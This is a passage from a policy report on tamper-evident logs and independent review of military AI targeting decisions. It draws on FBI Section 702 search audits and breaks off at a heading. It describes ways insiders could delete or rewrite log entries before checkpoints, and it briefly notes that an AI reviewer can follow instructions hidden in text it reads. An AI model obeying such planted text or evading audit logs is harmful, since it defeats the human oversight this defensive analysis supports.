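They do not establish that the log is complete either, and Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their goals. The FBI, for example, had a tool for searching surveillance data but did not log the searches made with it.

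Entries can also disappear by accident. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, had several programs write to one log at the same time. With two programs, 9.66% of the entries vanished without any error message, and with eight, 31.32% did. Making each program wait its turn eliminated the losses but made each write take about 4.5 times as long. Buyers of a targeting system that takes in data from dozens of sources should ask for this test before they consider forgery. Jing also found that the software silently skipped damaged lines when reading the log, so someone has to count them separately.

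Receipts make it harder to leave messages out of a log deliberately. In *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a design for fleets of robots, each machine signs its messages and cites the messages it acted on. If someone deletes an order from the record, the receiving battery's acknowledgement still cites it, and the checking program lists the order as missing. The method assumes that nobody steals the signing keys and that everything that influences the machines passes through the recorded channel. An order given by telephone would break the second assumption.

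For planned strikes, though not for air defence, a force could build launchers that cannot fire without a signed receipt from the log.

Physical counts provide an independent check on the log. If a battery had 40 interceptors on Monday and 37 on Friday, with no deliveries, the log should contain three launches. Investigators can compare logged patrols with fuel records and vehicle trackers in the same way. The method works less well for decisions that move nothing, such as a refusal or an officer's removal of a target from a list.

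The most recent entries need separate protection because someone can delete them before the next checkpoint and leave a shorter log that still looks valid. One remedy is to send witnesses a checkpoint every minute, even when there are no new entries. If one doesn't arrive, the witnesses know something is wrong, although they cannot distinguish deliberate deletion from a radio failure.

### Vehicles out of contact

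A drone that loses its radio link has to keep its log on board. If the drone is then destroyed, every entry since the last upload is lost. The largest possible loss is the number of entries per second multiplied by the time between uploads. A drone that makes two entries a second and uploads every 30 seconds can lose up to 60 entries, or 30 on average. If jamming blocks the link for 20 minutes before the drone crashes, it loses 2,400 entries.

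Uploading more often helps while the link works. At the 512 bytes per entry that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured, 60 entries take up about 31 kilobytes, excluding images. A very poor link might carry only the latest hash, which is 32 bytes. If the drone returns, investigators can use that hash to detect any later change to what it had recorded up to that point. If it does not return, the hash proves only that it had recorded something, which is of little use to an investigator.

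Even after a drone returns, anyone with access to it and its current keys may be able to rewrite its newest log entries until a hash of them reaches a witness. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculate that, at one entry a second, publishing a root after every 10 entries leaves up to 10 seconds of the log exposed, while publishing after every 1,000 leaves up to about 17 minutes exposed. The central log should record when each batch arrived alongside the drone's own timestamps for the entries, so that a reviewer can see how long they were under one unit's control.

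When bandwidth is short, a drone should send the approval, the software version and the frame that triggered an attack before routine position reports. Drones flying together could also store one another's latest entries, so that the loss of one does not erase its record.

Some munitions have no link after launch, so their record ends on the launcher, which should at least keep the settings and target data it loaded. When any vehicle is lost, the central log needs a new entry stating the number of the last entry received, the time of last contact and the estimated number of missing entries. Otherwise, a reviewer a year later may assume that nothing happened during the gap.

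### Measured costs

In 2026, Bindschaedler and colleagues, and separately Beshane, measured the overhead of protecting log entries. They tested different programs on ordinary computers, so the rows below are only roughly comparable.

| Operation | Typical cost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Plain entry without protection | 20 microseconds, 272 bytes | Bindschaedler and colleagues |
| Entry in a hash chain, with trees and signed roots | 48 microseconds, 512 bytes | Bindschaedler and colleagues |
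| Signed entry, not yet safely on disk | 142 microseconds | Beshane |
| Signed entry, safely on disk before the system replies | 16 milliseconds | Beshane |
| Building and signing a tree of 100,000 entries | 97 milliseconds | Beshane |
| Checking one inclusion proof in that tree | 4 microseconds | Beshane |

The calculations that make a log tamper-evident add almost no delay. The delay comes from waiting for the entry to be written to disk, which takes about 113 times as long as leaving it in the computer's temporary memory. Beshane argues that every design must choose between waiting for the disk and replying sooner. If the system replies before the entry is on disk, a power failure in the next moment can erase the record of an action that has already begun. Beshane's signed receipts therefore state whether the entry had reached the disk.

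With disk writes, Beshane's system handled about 240 entries a second, or some 20 million a day. That is far more than the dispatch decisions in any known campaign, so a force can use this slower setting for every approval and keep the faster one for streams of sensor data. But delays grow when entries have to queue, and the typical wait rose from 4 milliseconds with one program thread sending requests to 32 milliseconds with eight.

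Averages also hide occasional pauses. In the test by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the system built and signed a new tree at every hundredth entry, and the slowest 1% of entries took about 30 milliseconds or more. An engineer could move that work to a separate processor so that it never delays an interceptor.

### A blockchain or a few witnesses

A public blockchain is a record kept by thousands of independent computers, and its older parts are hard to rewrite. A force could publish the root of its log there every few minutes while keeping the entries secret. Bindschaedler and colleagues compared five options and argue that this is the only one that doesn't require the parties to a dispute to have agreed beforehand on whom to trust. Anyone can check the root, and it remains available even if the organisation that published it closes.

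The cost of publishing the roots depends mainly on the network used. For 100,000 entries, with a root published after every 100, Bindschaedler and colleagues project a cost of $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Many of these cheaper networks rely on a single operator to order transactions, so an outage could delay publication.

The argument for a blockchain is weaker in defence, because a state can name witnesses in law before any dispute begins, for instance a court, the legislature's auditor and a body in an allied country. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a witnessed log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler where the parties have agreed on an auditor. They did not test either against their own system, so their measurements cannot show that a blockchain performs better.

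Publishing roots can also reveal information. If the system publishes one after every 100 entries, an enemy can infer from a sudden burst that the force is making many more decisions than usual, perhaps because an attack is about to start. Publishing at fixed times prevents this. A private blockchain whose computers all belong to the defence ministry also avoids the leak, but it gives outsiders hardly more protection than an ordinary database, because the ministry could order every computer to accept an altered history.

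The best argument for public roots is that some people trust none of the state's institutions. Relatives of someone killed abroad may see little difference between a ministry and its national auditor. For them, a root that anyone could have copied on the day is better evidence than a signature from an official they have never heard of. Roots can be made public without a blockchain. In 1995 the company Surety began printing hashes of its customers' records in The New York Times, and a forger would have had to alter the copies in libraries around the world. A force would get most of the benefit from using four or five independent witnesses and publishing one root a day in a newspaper or official gazette, and its log would not depend on a cryptocurrency.

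Neither approach preserves the entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that if the only copy of an entry is lost, a published root proves that a log existed but cannot restore its contents.

### Corrections and lawful destruction

Records contain mistakes, so a log that nobody may change needs a way to correct them. The usual method is to leave the original entry in place and add a new one that gives the original's number and hash, the correct information, the reason for the correction and the name of the person making it. Central Command's account of Baghuz shows why both versions matter. Just Security notes that Central Command later corrected its account to say that the strikes had involved three 500-pound munitions and no 2,000-pound ones. A reviewer would want to know what the first figure was based on, who had relied on it, and for how long.

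The software that displays the log should show each correction next to the entry it corrects. Otherwise, a reader who opens only entry 2 may never learn that it was withdrawn in entry 9,417.

Destruction is harder to reconcile with a permanent log, because privacy law or an official schedule may require an agency to delete names, images or whole entries after a certain date. The agency can solve this by putting only the hash of each entry's contents into the chain and storing the contents separately, as Bindschaedler and colleagues do. It can then delete the contents without breaking the chain. It should add an entry stating what it destroyed, under which rule, and who approved it, so that a reviewer can tell lawful destruction from a gap.

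Deletion also has to cover the back-ups and the copies that outside bodies hold. One way is to encrypt each entry with its own key and destroy that key when the entry is due for deletion, which makes every copy unreadable at once. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, however, software derives the keys for individual entries from a key for the whole batch, so anyone who keeps the batch key can recreate a key that the agency has destroyed. The agency would have to destroy or replace the batch key as well.

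A complaint or investigation should automatically stop the destruction of log records, and only someone outside the unit under investigation should be able to restart it. There was an instruction to preserve everything on the British server, but nothing prevented a contractor from running an erasure program.

The date set for destroying records should be many years away. According to Forces News' *Alleged SAS executions and claims of a cover-up*, the military police investigation covered 675 allegations and closed in 2019 without referring anyone for prosecution. The public inquiry was still holding hearings on it in the autumn of 2026, 13 to 16 years after the raids. Records of the raids kept for only ten years would have been destroyed by then.

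### Signatures that have to last

A court in 2050 may have to decide whether a signature made today is genuine. Most signature algorithms used today rely on mathematical problems that a large enough quantum computer could solve, which would let its owner work out private keys and forge signatures. In August 2024 NIST published its first post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand such attacks.

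Beshane's system signs with the Ed25519 algorithm, and the one by Bindschaedler and colleagues uses ECDSA. Neither algorithm is in the post-quantum standards, and a large quantum computer could break both. Nobody knows when such a computer will exist, so anyone buying a log for long-term use should plan to replace these algorithms.

If a signature algorithm is broken, someone could forge a checkpoint in 2035 and date it 2026, so an old signature would prove little by itself. An agency can guard against this by re-signing the log while the old signatures are still trustworthy. Each checkpoint includes the hash of the one before, so a single new signature on the latest checkpoint covers the whole history, provided that the hash function is still sound. This could be done in an afternoon. Re-signing after the algorithm is broken would only confirm whatever the log contained by then, including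 any forgeries.

New logs should use a post-quantum signature from the start, perhaps together with a conventional one so that a forger has to break both. Post-quantum signatures are larger than conventional ones. One standard, SLH-DSA, relies only on the strength of a hash function, and its smallest signatures take 7,856 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519. Adding one to every entry would make a 512-byte entry about sixteen times as large, whereas signing a checkpoint every minute adds about 11 megabytes a day, which is easy to store.

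Copies held by witnesses are a second defence that depends less on signatures. If a court, an auditor and a library have each held the same root since 2026, their matching copies are evidence of its date even after the signature on it can no longer be trusted.

Hash functions can weaken too. In 2017 researchers produced two different documents with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function. An insider who could do this with SHA-256 might prepare two versions of an entry in advance, log one and present the other at a trial. Nobody has publicly shown such an attack on SHA-256. If one seems likely, the agency should rehash the original entries with a stronger function and have witnesses sign the new root. It cannot rehash entries whose contents it has lawfully destroyed, so it can protect only their old hashes.

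An adversary who steals one of the full encrypted copies held outside the force now can keep it and read it once the encryption fails. Re-encrypting the log later will not protect the stolen copy. The force should therefore move the keys that protect these copies to post-quantum methods before the signatures, which it can still renew in time.

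## Who should review the log

Hashes and outside witnesses preserve the evidence, but someone still has to read the entries and act on them. Several kinds of official could do this, but none is both quick and independent. In the United States, the offices that know most about civilian casualties and about weapon faults lost most of their staff in 2025.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs access to any entry, with its images and linked notes, without asking the unit that made it. If the unit chooses which entries to hand over, the reviewer can check only those. The reviewer also needs security clearance for the sources behind each entry. A lawyer who is cleared to read the strike order but not the informant's report cannot judge whether the unit identified the target properly.

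The reviewer needs to be independent, which means that they had no part in the decision and that nobody who did controls their pay or next posting. They need enough technical skill to rerun the software and interpret a confidence score. They also need the power to demand further evidence, such as testimony or a record that the log omits, and the power to act, for example by suspending a system or sending a case to prosecutors. They need enough time for the number of entries.

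Reviewers can fail to get access to records even when no one formally refuses it. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, evaluated the department's program for limiting civilian harm but could not access the software tool that tracked the program's progress. Policy officials said the data would not be useful because units had entered their progress incorrectly. Inspectors would normally want to see such data, because the errors are part of what they need to inspect.

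### The candidates compared

Military lawyers know the rules and usually have the right clearance. But lawyers attached to a command often advise on strikes beforehand, so they might be reviewing their own advice. They also have little power to act on what they find. Dean Korsak, the Air Force lawyer who suspected that a unit had falsified its log after the Baghuz strike, eventually emailed a Senate committee. In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force.

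An investigator from another command can interview everyone involved and bring in experts, but a senior officer usually sets the terms of the inquiry and decides what to do with its findings. These investigations also tend to begin only after someone reports harm, so they miss log entries that nobody has complained about.

Civilian-harm staff study how people live around a possible target and examine reports of casualties. They can compare log entries with reports from hospitals, journalists and relatives, which few other reviewers do. Some also acted as a "red team" that argued against proposed strikes, according to *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), a ProPublica investigation republished by Defense One. No one should review a strike they argued about beforehand.

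The inspector general is more independent, but federal law lets the Secretary of Defense halt an inquiry that involves sensitive operational plans, as long as Congress is told. The office also depends on others to carry out its recommendations. In May 2026 it recommended a plan to ensure that the department complied with the law on civilian harm. The under secretary for policy did not agree that a plan was needed, and the inspector general could only mark the recommendation "unresolved" and ask for details.

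Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to check whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Its staff are better placed than most to notice repeated errors, such as an image model mistaking cranes for launchers, but they do not judge whether a particular strike was justified.

Congressional committees can change the law, withhold money and issue subpoenas, but a subpoena normally needs the majority's support, so members of the minority often have to rely on letters. The Office of Senator Warren (2026) published a letter asking Hegseth 26 questions about cuts to the testing office and giving him two weeks to answer. Committees also work mostly from summaries. The number of reports Congress requires from the Pentagon rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, and officials now use AI to help write them, according to Fortune (2026). A committee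 that wants to know why software recommended a building as a target should therefore ask for the log entry itself. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called for a hearing on how US forces distinguish civilians from combatants, including AI's role.

Courts can make binding findings, but only about the cases that reach them. American courts have often declined to judge military strikes. In 2010, for example, a federal appeals court dismissed a suit over the 1998 missile attack on a Sudanese pharmaceutical plant, holding that the decision to strike was a political question.

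Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner offers a different model. The commissioner is a senior judge whose office reviews surveillance by intelligence agencies, the police and other bodies. The office's judges must approve many warrants before they take effect, and its inspectors examine records afterwards. Agencies must by law give the office the information it asks for. If a serious error has harmed someone, the commissioner must tell that person if doing so is in the public interest. The office does not review military strikes, but a state could create a similar one for dispatch decisions.

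International investigators are independent of the force but rarely see its log. In 2022, a Dutch court convicted three men for their roles in the downing of flight MH17 over Ukraine, relying heavily on intercepted calls, photographs and video. That evidence showed where the missile came from, but not who ordered the launch or why.

| Reviewer | Access and clearance | Independence | Technical skill | Power to demand more | Power to act | Time |
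|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit commander | Full, for own unit | None | Usually low | Within the unit | Immediate | Very little |
| Military lawyer | Usually good, within own command | Low if they advised on the strike | Low | Little | Advice only | Little |
| Investigator from outside the command | Full, for one incident | Fair | Can bring experts | Within the terms set | Recommendations | Weeks or months |
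| Civilian-harm staff | Depends on the command | Fair if placed outside it | High on civilian life, lower on software | Little | Advice only | Depends on staffing |
| Inspector general | Broad, but the Secretary can block it | High | Can hire experts | Strong | Recommendations and referrals | Months per evaluation |
| Testing office | Test data; would need access to the log | High | High | Mainly over tests | Reports on the system | Short since the cuts |
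| Legislative committees | On request | High | Low, with help from auditors | Subpoenas, with a majority | Laws and budgets | Little per case |
| Courts and prosecutors | One case at a time | High for courts, varies for prosecutors | Expert witnesses | Strong, subject to secrecy claims | Binding orders or charges | Often years |
| Standing commissioner | Full, if the law grants it | High | Own inspectors | Strong | Reports; in Britain, can refuse warrants | Continuous |
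| Software vendor | Whatever the customer sends | Commercial interest | Highest on its own model | None | Can correct the model | Depends on contract |
| International inquiry | Usually none | High | Varies | Weak against an unwilling state | Publishes findings | Often years |

### Review inside the chain of command

One argument for letting commanders review their own units' decisions is speed. If the target database lists a clinic as a barracks, a commander who notices at noon can stop that evening's strike, whereas an inspector general might report the error a year later. Commanders also know things that a log entry may leave out, such as that the unit had been under rocket fire all morning. Keeping the review inside the command gives the enemy fewer people to bribe or hack. Commanders are legally responsible for preventing violations by their forces, which is difficult if they do not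 know what those forces decided.

The main objection is that they would be judging themselves. In May 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, told a House committee that of a few dozen allegations of civilian casualties in the Iran war, he and his staff had matched only one, at the school in Minab, to an American strike. Sources told Bowman (2026), *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program*, that scores of incidents deserved at least a first review, though many involved Israeli strikes. Cooper may have been right, but The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reports that he also said the military had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. If so, failing to match an allegation to a strike is weak evidence that US forces were not responsible.

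A dispute over a missile strike on an Iranian sports complex shows how an outside reviewer could help. Analysts told news organisations that a video appeared to show an American missile called a PrSM hitting the site. Central Command replied that it had fired none in the area and that the missile in the video was much larger than a PrSM. The public has only the command's word for this, and the command would be at fault if the analysts were right. An outside reviewer with access to the launch records and stock counts could probably settle whether any PrSMs were fired there.

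Outside reviewers may judge a decision with hindsight, as defenders of internal review argue. A good log entry reduces that risk because it records the screen the officer saw and how long they had to decide. Secrecy is a weaker objection to outside review than it looks, since inspectors general and some judges already handle classified material and could read the log on the force's own premises.

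The need for speed is a reason for the commander to check the log immediately, but an independent reviewer can still check it a month later. Commanders should therefore review entries to stop further harm, and someone else should decide whether an officer acted properly. Independent judgment matters even more with automated dispatch, because the commander may have chosen the confidence threshold that caused the error.

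Many commanders seem to accept help from specialists. In early 2025 Hegseth asked them to choose one of three options: cut civilian-harm staff by 65%, keep only a small central office, or end the program. According to Defense One, nine chose the smallest cut and two rejected all three options. Central Command's leaders warned that ending or scaling back the program would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. The Army's civilian leaders disagreed and called the program redundant.

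### Giving each reviewer part of the log

Since no single reviewer passes every test, a force can divide the work. The commander would read the unit's entries the same day and correct urgent faults. A review team outside the command would read the serious cases and a random sample, with full access to the images and sources. An inspector general or commissioner would recheck some entries the team had cleared and look for gaps in the log.

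Other reviewers need less of the log. A legislative committee could receive error rates by unit and software version, and request individual entries to read in a secure room. A court would receive the entries for its case, with proof that they came from the sealed log. The vendor's engineers might need only an image, the settings and the model's output, without the location or the informant's name.

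Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose a system in which commercial models produce analysis, while state-controlled software routes the requests, applies the rules and requires approval before any action. The state would keep its own log of the prompts, model version, rules triggered, human interventions and results. Wei and Shu did not build or test the system. The design would keep a supplier from controlling the evidence, but it would not make the state's reviewers independent.

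Dividing the log among reviewers can hide faults that show up only when two parts are read together. For example, an engineer may see a correctly recognised truck, while a civilian-harm analyst sees a hospital at the same coordinates. At least one reviewer outside the command therefore has to be able to read the whole log. The unit under review should not decide what to redact for the other reviewers.

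The unit also should not know in advance which entries reviewers will sample. One safe method is to seal the month's log and then have an outside witness draw a random number that determines the sample. Anyone with the number and the selection program can check that the reviewer did not skip an awkward case.

### American offices in 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon had built some of the capacity for such a scheme by early 2025. The inspector general found that it had mostly completed seven of the eleven objectives in its 2022 plan on civilian harm and partly completed the other four. A database of incidents was due to start operating on 1 October 2025. The Army then stopped funding it, and as of September 2025 the program's steering committee had not met since December 2024. Several parts of the department had begun dismantling the program, although Hegseth had not formally announced a decision.

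| Office | Before the cuts | After the cuts | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian-harm staff across the Pentagon | Just under 200 | About two dozen | April 2026 proposal for 70 full-time staff; not approved by late August |
| Central Command's civilian-harm team | 16, or 10 by another account | 1 | 1 in July 2026 |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | 40 | 9 | 9 in July 2026 |
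| Testing office, civilian posts | 126, of which 106 were filled | 30 | 45 in January 2026 |

The accounts differ on some starting figures (Bowman puts the original civilian-harm staff at more than 150), but they agree that few people remained when the war with Iran began. Central Command had said it needed at least nine people for this work. Two defence officials told The Intercept that the Center's remaining staff were not allowed to investigate major incidents such as the Minab strike. The watchdog group Airwars also found that Southern Command had no way to receive the group's evidence of civilian casualties in Venezuela. The Pentagon told Airwars to send the evidence to the depleted Center.

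Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, proposed the partial restoration. Under the plan, regional commands could rebuild their teams and the Center would move from the Army to the Joint Staff. The move would give the Center more influence, but 70 people would still be little more than a third of the original workforce.

The testing office has recovered slightly more. Hegseth ordered the office to reorganise in May 2025 to remove what he called redundant work, and estimated this would save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The staffing table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows 30 civilian posts in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Its rows for May 2025 add up to only 89, so the table may omit some of the original 126. The office's oversight list fell from 265 programs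 to 173.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the changes streamlined some processes. But remaining staff said they had to oversee weapons outside their expertise, and a halted contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months. By the end of July 2026, the office had removed its unclassified annual reports from its website, as Terrill's *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) also describes. Outsiders had used those reports to find out whether a weapon had passed its tests.

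Congress responded in the 2026 defence act by requiring the Secretary to request enough money for the testing office to do its job. But the next budget request proposed cutting the office's funds by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would give the office new duties to test military AI.

The office for responsible AI was also understaffed. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports GAO's finding that the office had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. Its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has since renamed the parent organisation, and that experts are asking it to publish more about its work.

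Inspectors general have also been weakened. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, cites current and former officials who said the administration had fired several inspectors general and lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force. The Pentagon's office is still working, however, and in May 2026 it announced an evaluation of how Southern Command selects and strikes targets (DoD Inspector General, 2026).

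### What vendors can see

A vendor's engineers may understand a model better than anyone in the military, but they may not know what it was used for. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that eight companies agreed in May 2026 to deploy AI on the Pentagon's classified networks "for lawful operational use". The full contracts are not public, and no public evidence shows that they let the companies inspect individual uses.

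Anthropic was not among the eight, after a dispute over limits on military use of its Claude models. Maven was reportedly running Claude at the time of the Minab strike. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*. He added that a human makes the final decision. His statement suggests that a vendor may be unable to say whether its model was involved in a strike, though it is not evidence either way about Claude.

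The military can have the opposite problem. Wei and Shu use the term "audit asymmetry" for cases in which the supplier holds the information needed to explain a model's behaviour. The customer may know that a model refused a request or changed its answer after an update, but not why. The bipartisan bill that Vincent describes would reduce this gap for the Pentagon. Large AI contractors would have to tell it about thefts of their models within 72 hours and about worrying model behaviour within seven days of judging it material. The bill's main provisions do not address what the companies may see.

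Contracts could require a vendor to keep each deployed version of its model and help reviewers rerun it. The vendor's security-cleared engineers could help on government computers, so that the company never held the strike data. Their findings would need an independent check, because the vendor has a financial reason to blame the operator or the database.

### How many entries people can read

At 1,000 dispatches a day and 30 minutes for each, full review takes 500 hours a day, or about 63 people working eight-hour shifts. If each person works five days a week, covering all seven days takes about 88 people, before allowing for holidays and illness.

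A team of 63 reviewers would be large but possible, since the Pentagon's civilian-harm program once had more than twice as many people. Cooper said in May that US forces had used 13,629 munitions in the Iran war. If each munition had its own log entry, which probably overstates the number of decisions, the 63 reviewers could read every entry in 14 working days. Central Command's civilian-harm team, which has one person left, would need more than three years.

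Reviewing a random sample takes much less work than reviewing the whole log. Suppose a month's log has 30,000 entries and 1% of them are faulty. The chance that 300 random entries are all sound is about 0.99^300, or 5%, so a sample of that size has about a 95% chance of containing at least one faulty entry. Reviewing the sample takes 150 hours, or roughly one person's month.

If only 0.1% of entries are faulty, the same sample has just a 26% chance of containing one. Raising that chance back to 95% would take nine people reviewing about 3,000 entries. Even at that rate, 30 entries that month would be faulty, and any of them could record a strike on a family's home.

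These percentages also hold only if the reviewer recognises every fault. If the reviewer misses half of them, the chance of finding one in the first case falls from 95% to 78%. Supervisors can measure how often reviewers miss faults by slipping invented faulty entries into the review queue, though never into the log itself, and counting how many they catch.

If a reviewer finds no faults in a sample of 300 entries, the true fault rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%, or 300 faulty entries in the month. Reviewers can use sampling to show that a problem is common, as audits of the FBI's database searches can do, but they cannot rule out a fault in a particular strike without reading its entry.

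### Machine-assisted review

Ordinary software, without AI, can check every entry within minutes for simple faults such as missing fields, images older than the rules allow, identical reasons given for different strikes, and targets that one officer refused and another later approved. A reviewer can verify each result.

AI could go further, for example by comparing an operator's description with the video. Suppose it catches 90% of faulty entries and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. In the month with 30 faulty entries among 30,000, it would flag 27 of them along with about 1,500 sound ones. Reading all of these roughly 1,525 entries would take between four and five reviewers, who would read about 57 for each fault they found. That is far better than random sampling, but three faulty entries would go unflagged, and tired reviewers might dismiss some of the 27. Reviewers should also sample the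 unflagged entries, because otherwise they won't learn what the AI misses.

People will be tempted to let the AI do more of the review. The Intercept reported that in an Army exercise, an AI assistant cut the time needed to assess the civilian surroundings of an operation by 97%. That was a planning task, and the figure measures speed, not accuracy. The same saving would reduce a 30-minute review to 54 seconds, leaving a person time to do little more than approve the AI's summary. The review would then recreate the problem it was meant to detect.

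An AI reviewer may also have the same weaknesses as the software it checks, especially if one company built both. If both models mistake the same kind of crane for a launcher, their agreement is not evidence that it was one. A language model can also follow instructions hidden in text it reads, such as an intercepted message attached to an entry. If a strike hits a schoolyard that no database lists, analysing the log will not reveal the schoolyard. GAO (2026) states that, in its own audits, AI cannot replace first-hand evidence from site visits and the people affected.

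### Which entries need full review

People should review an entry in full if any of these applies:

- Someone inside or outside the force reports that a civilian was killed, injured or wrongly detained.
- A school, hospital, home or other civilian site lay within reach of the weapon's effects.
- The target's database listing was overdue for a check, or the approver did not open a linked warning.
- Someone had refused the same target earlier, or the approver overrode the software.
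- A required field is missing, or someone corrected the entry after the result was known.
- The result is still unknown after two weeks. Without this rule, a unit could avoid review by never finding out whom it had hit.

A force should also fully review the first few hundred entries from any new software version and every decision to switch on an automatic firing mode. It can sample the rest, such as interceptions over empty fields, patrols that stopped nobody and the movement of unarmed vehicles. The sample should include routine refusals.

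If 60 of the day's 1,000 entries met these conditions and each took two hours, full review would take 120 hours. Reviewing ten random entries from the remainder for half an hour each would add five hours a day and produce a sample of 300 a month. This would take about 16 people a day, or a team of 22 to cover all seven days of the week. The figure of 60 is a guess for a force that mostly shoots down drones over open country. In a bombing campaign against a city, most entries might meet the conditions for full review, and even a team of 88, enough to spend half an hour on every entry, would be too small.

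## A tested example: the FBI's written reasons for searching surveillance data

No armed force appears to have published yearly figures on how well its officers justify dispatch decisions. The closest available test of a justification log comes from the FBI, whose staff must log a written reason each time they search a store of intercepted communications for an American. Justice Department lawyers outside the FBI read the reasons, and official reports give several years of results. A search is far less serious than a strike, but the record shows what happened when an agency introduced written reasons, tightened the rules for them and had outsiders check them.

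Since 2008, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) has let US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies without a separate court order for each target. The data also includes the communications of Americans who call or write to a target. The FBI received data on only about 3.7% of targets in 2024, but its staff can search the data it receives for an American's name, phone number or email address without a warrant.

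### How a search for an American works

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) describes the procedure for searching Section 702 data. The FBI's search system leaves out this data unless the user chooses to include it. The user must then state whether the search term identifies an American. If it does, the user writes down the specific facts that make the search reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. An FBI lawyer must approve the search beforehand unless it could help avert a threat to life, and the user enters the lawyer's name and the date of approval. Searches for politicians, political organisations or journalists also need approval from the FBI's deputy director.

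In an invented example, an agent investigating a foreign hacker wants to search for an engineer in Ohio. "Person of interest" would be a poor reason because it gives an auditor no fact to check. A better one would be "The hacker's account sent this address a malicious file on 3 March". The log entry has to contain the search term, the date, the user's identity and the written reason.

The Justice Department's National Security Division receives the logs every week. Since April 2024 it has reviewed every search the FBI labelled as being for an American, and it asks users for more evidence where necessary. It must report violations to Congress and to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and reviews the search rules each year. The inspector general examines the whole system from time to time. Congress gave the law an expiry date, so members had to vote periodically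 on whether to keep it. Together, these reviewers have most of what a good reviewer needs. The important exception is that the division's lawyers have no access of their own to the FBI's search systems.

### The record from 2018 to 2025

In 2018 the court found that the FBI's search practices violated both the statute and the Constitution. Three other intelligence agencies already required written reasons for searches about Americans, but the FBI did not. The FBI began requiring them in 2019, but let users pick a reason from a list. Serious violations continued. FBI staff searched for people arrested at protests in 2020, for suspects in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, for members of Congress and for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

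The best-known figure is over 278,000 improper searches of "raw FISA-acquired" information. *FISA Court's Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained* (Broukhim and Jovanovic, 2023) quotes it from a court opinion of April 2022, which the government released in May 2023. The phrase covers more than Section 702 data, because the FBI also holds information collected under individual FISA orders. News reports disagree about the period: Common Dreams dates the searches to 2020 and early 2021, while Fox News gives the year ending in November 2021. The figure shows that the problem was very large, but it can't be converted into an error rate without a firm period.

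The table combines the inspector general's figures with the 2025 total from Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*. Each reporting year ends in November, and the error rates cover slightly different periods.

| Year | Reported searches for Americans | Reviewed searches that failed the legal standard | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | No figure | Reasons from a list, since 2019 |
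| 2021 | 2,964,643 | 9.4% | Section 702 data off by default; lawyers approve large batches; reasons in the user's own words |
| 2022 | 119,383 | 3.1% | Senior approval for sensitive searches; new annual training |
| 2023 | 57,094 | No figure | Penalties for negligence; reason required before the search runs; lawyers approve all batches |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Under 1% (April 2024 to April 2025) | Lawyers approve every search for an American; Justice Department audits all of them |
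| 2025 | 7,413 | No figure | FBI starts logging a filter that had bypassed the rules |

One investigation into foreign attempts to hack American infrastructure accounted for most of the rise in 2021. The totals also depend on whether repeated searches for the same term are counted. Older official totals included them, which is why Just Security gives up to 3.4 million searches for 2021 and around 200,000 for 2022. The inspector general's table seems to leave them out for every year. On that basis, the total fell by 95% from 2022 to 2024, then rose by 34% in 2025. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which publishes the yearly totals, calls this a slight increase, though it is slight only compared with the earlier numbers.

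The 2024 law, the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, wrote many of the FBI's existing rules into statute and added the universal approval and audit requirements. In the year after it passed, the division reviewed 9,089 searches for Americans, counting repeats, and judged 127 of them (1.4%) improper. Of these, 68 failed the legal standard and most of the others lacked the right approval. Spelling mistakes caused 37 of the 68 failures, and in another 13 the user searched more broadly than the approval allowed. The user lacked sufficient facts to justify the search in only 18 cases, or 0.2% of the searches reviewed.

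A later government fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), gives a compliance rate of 98.9%. These results are good, but they all depend on the division's judgments. The inspector general did not assess individual searches, and the period covered was too short to show whether the improvement would last.

The rate also covers only searches that the FBI labelled correctly. The division reviewed about 11,200 searches labelled as not being for Americans and found that 66 were for Americans. One employee with outdated guidance had made 37 of them. A wrong label lets a search proceed without a written reason or a lawyer's approval, and at least one earlier employee had used a wrong label to avoid these requirements.

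### The filter that left no entries

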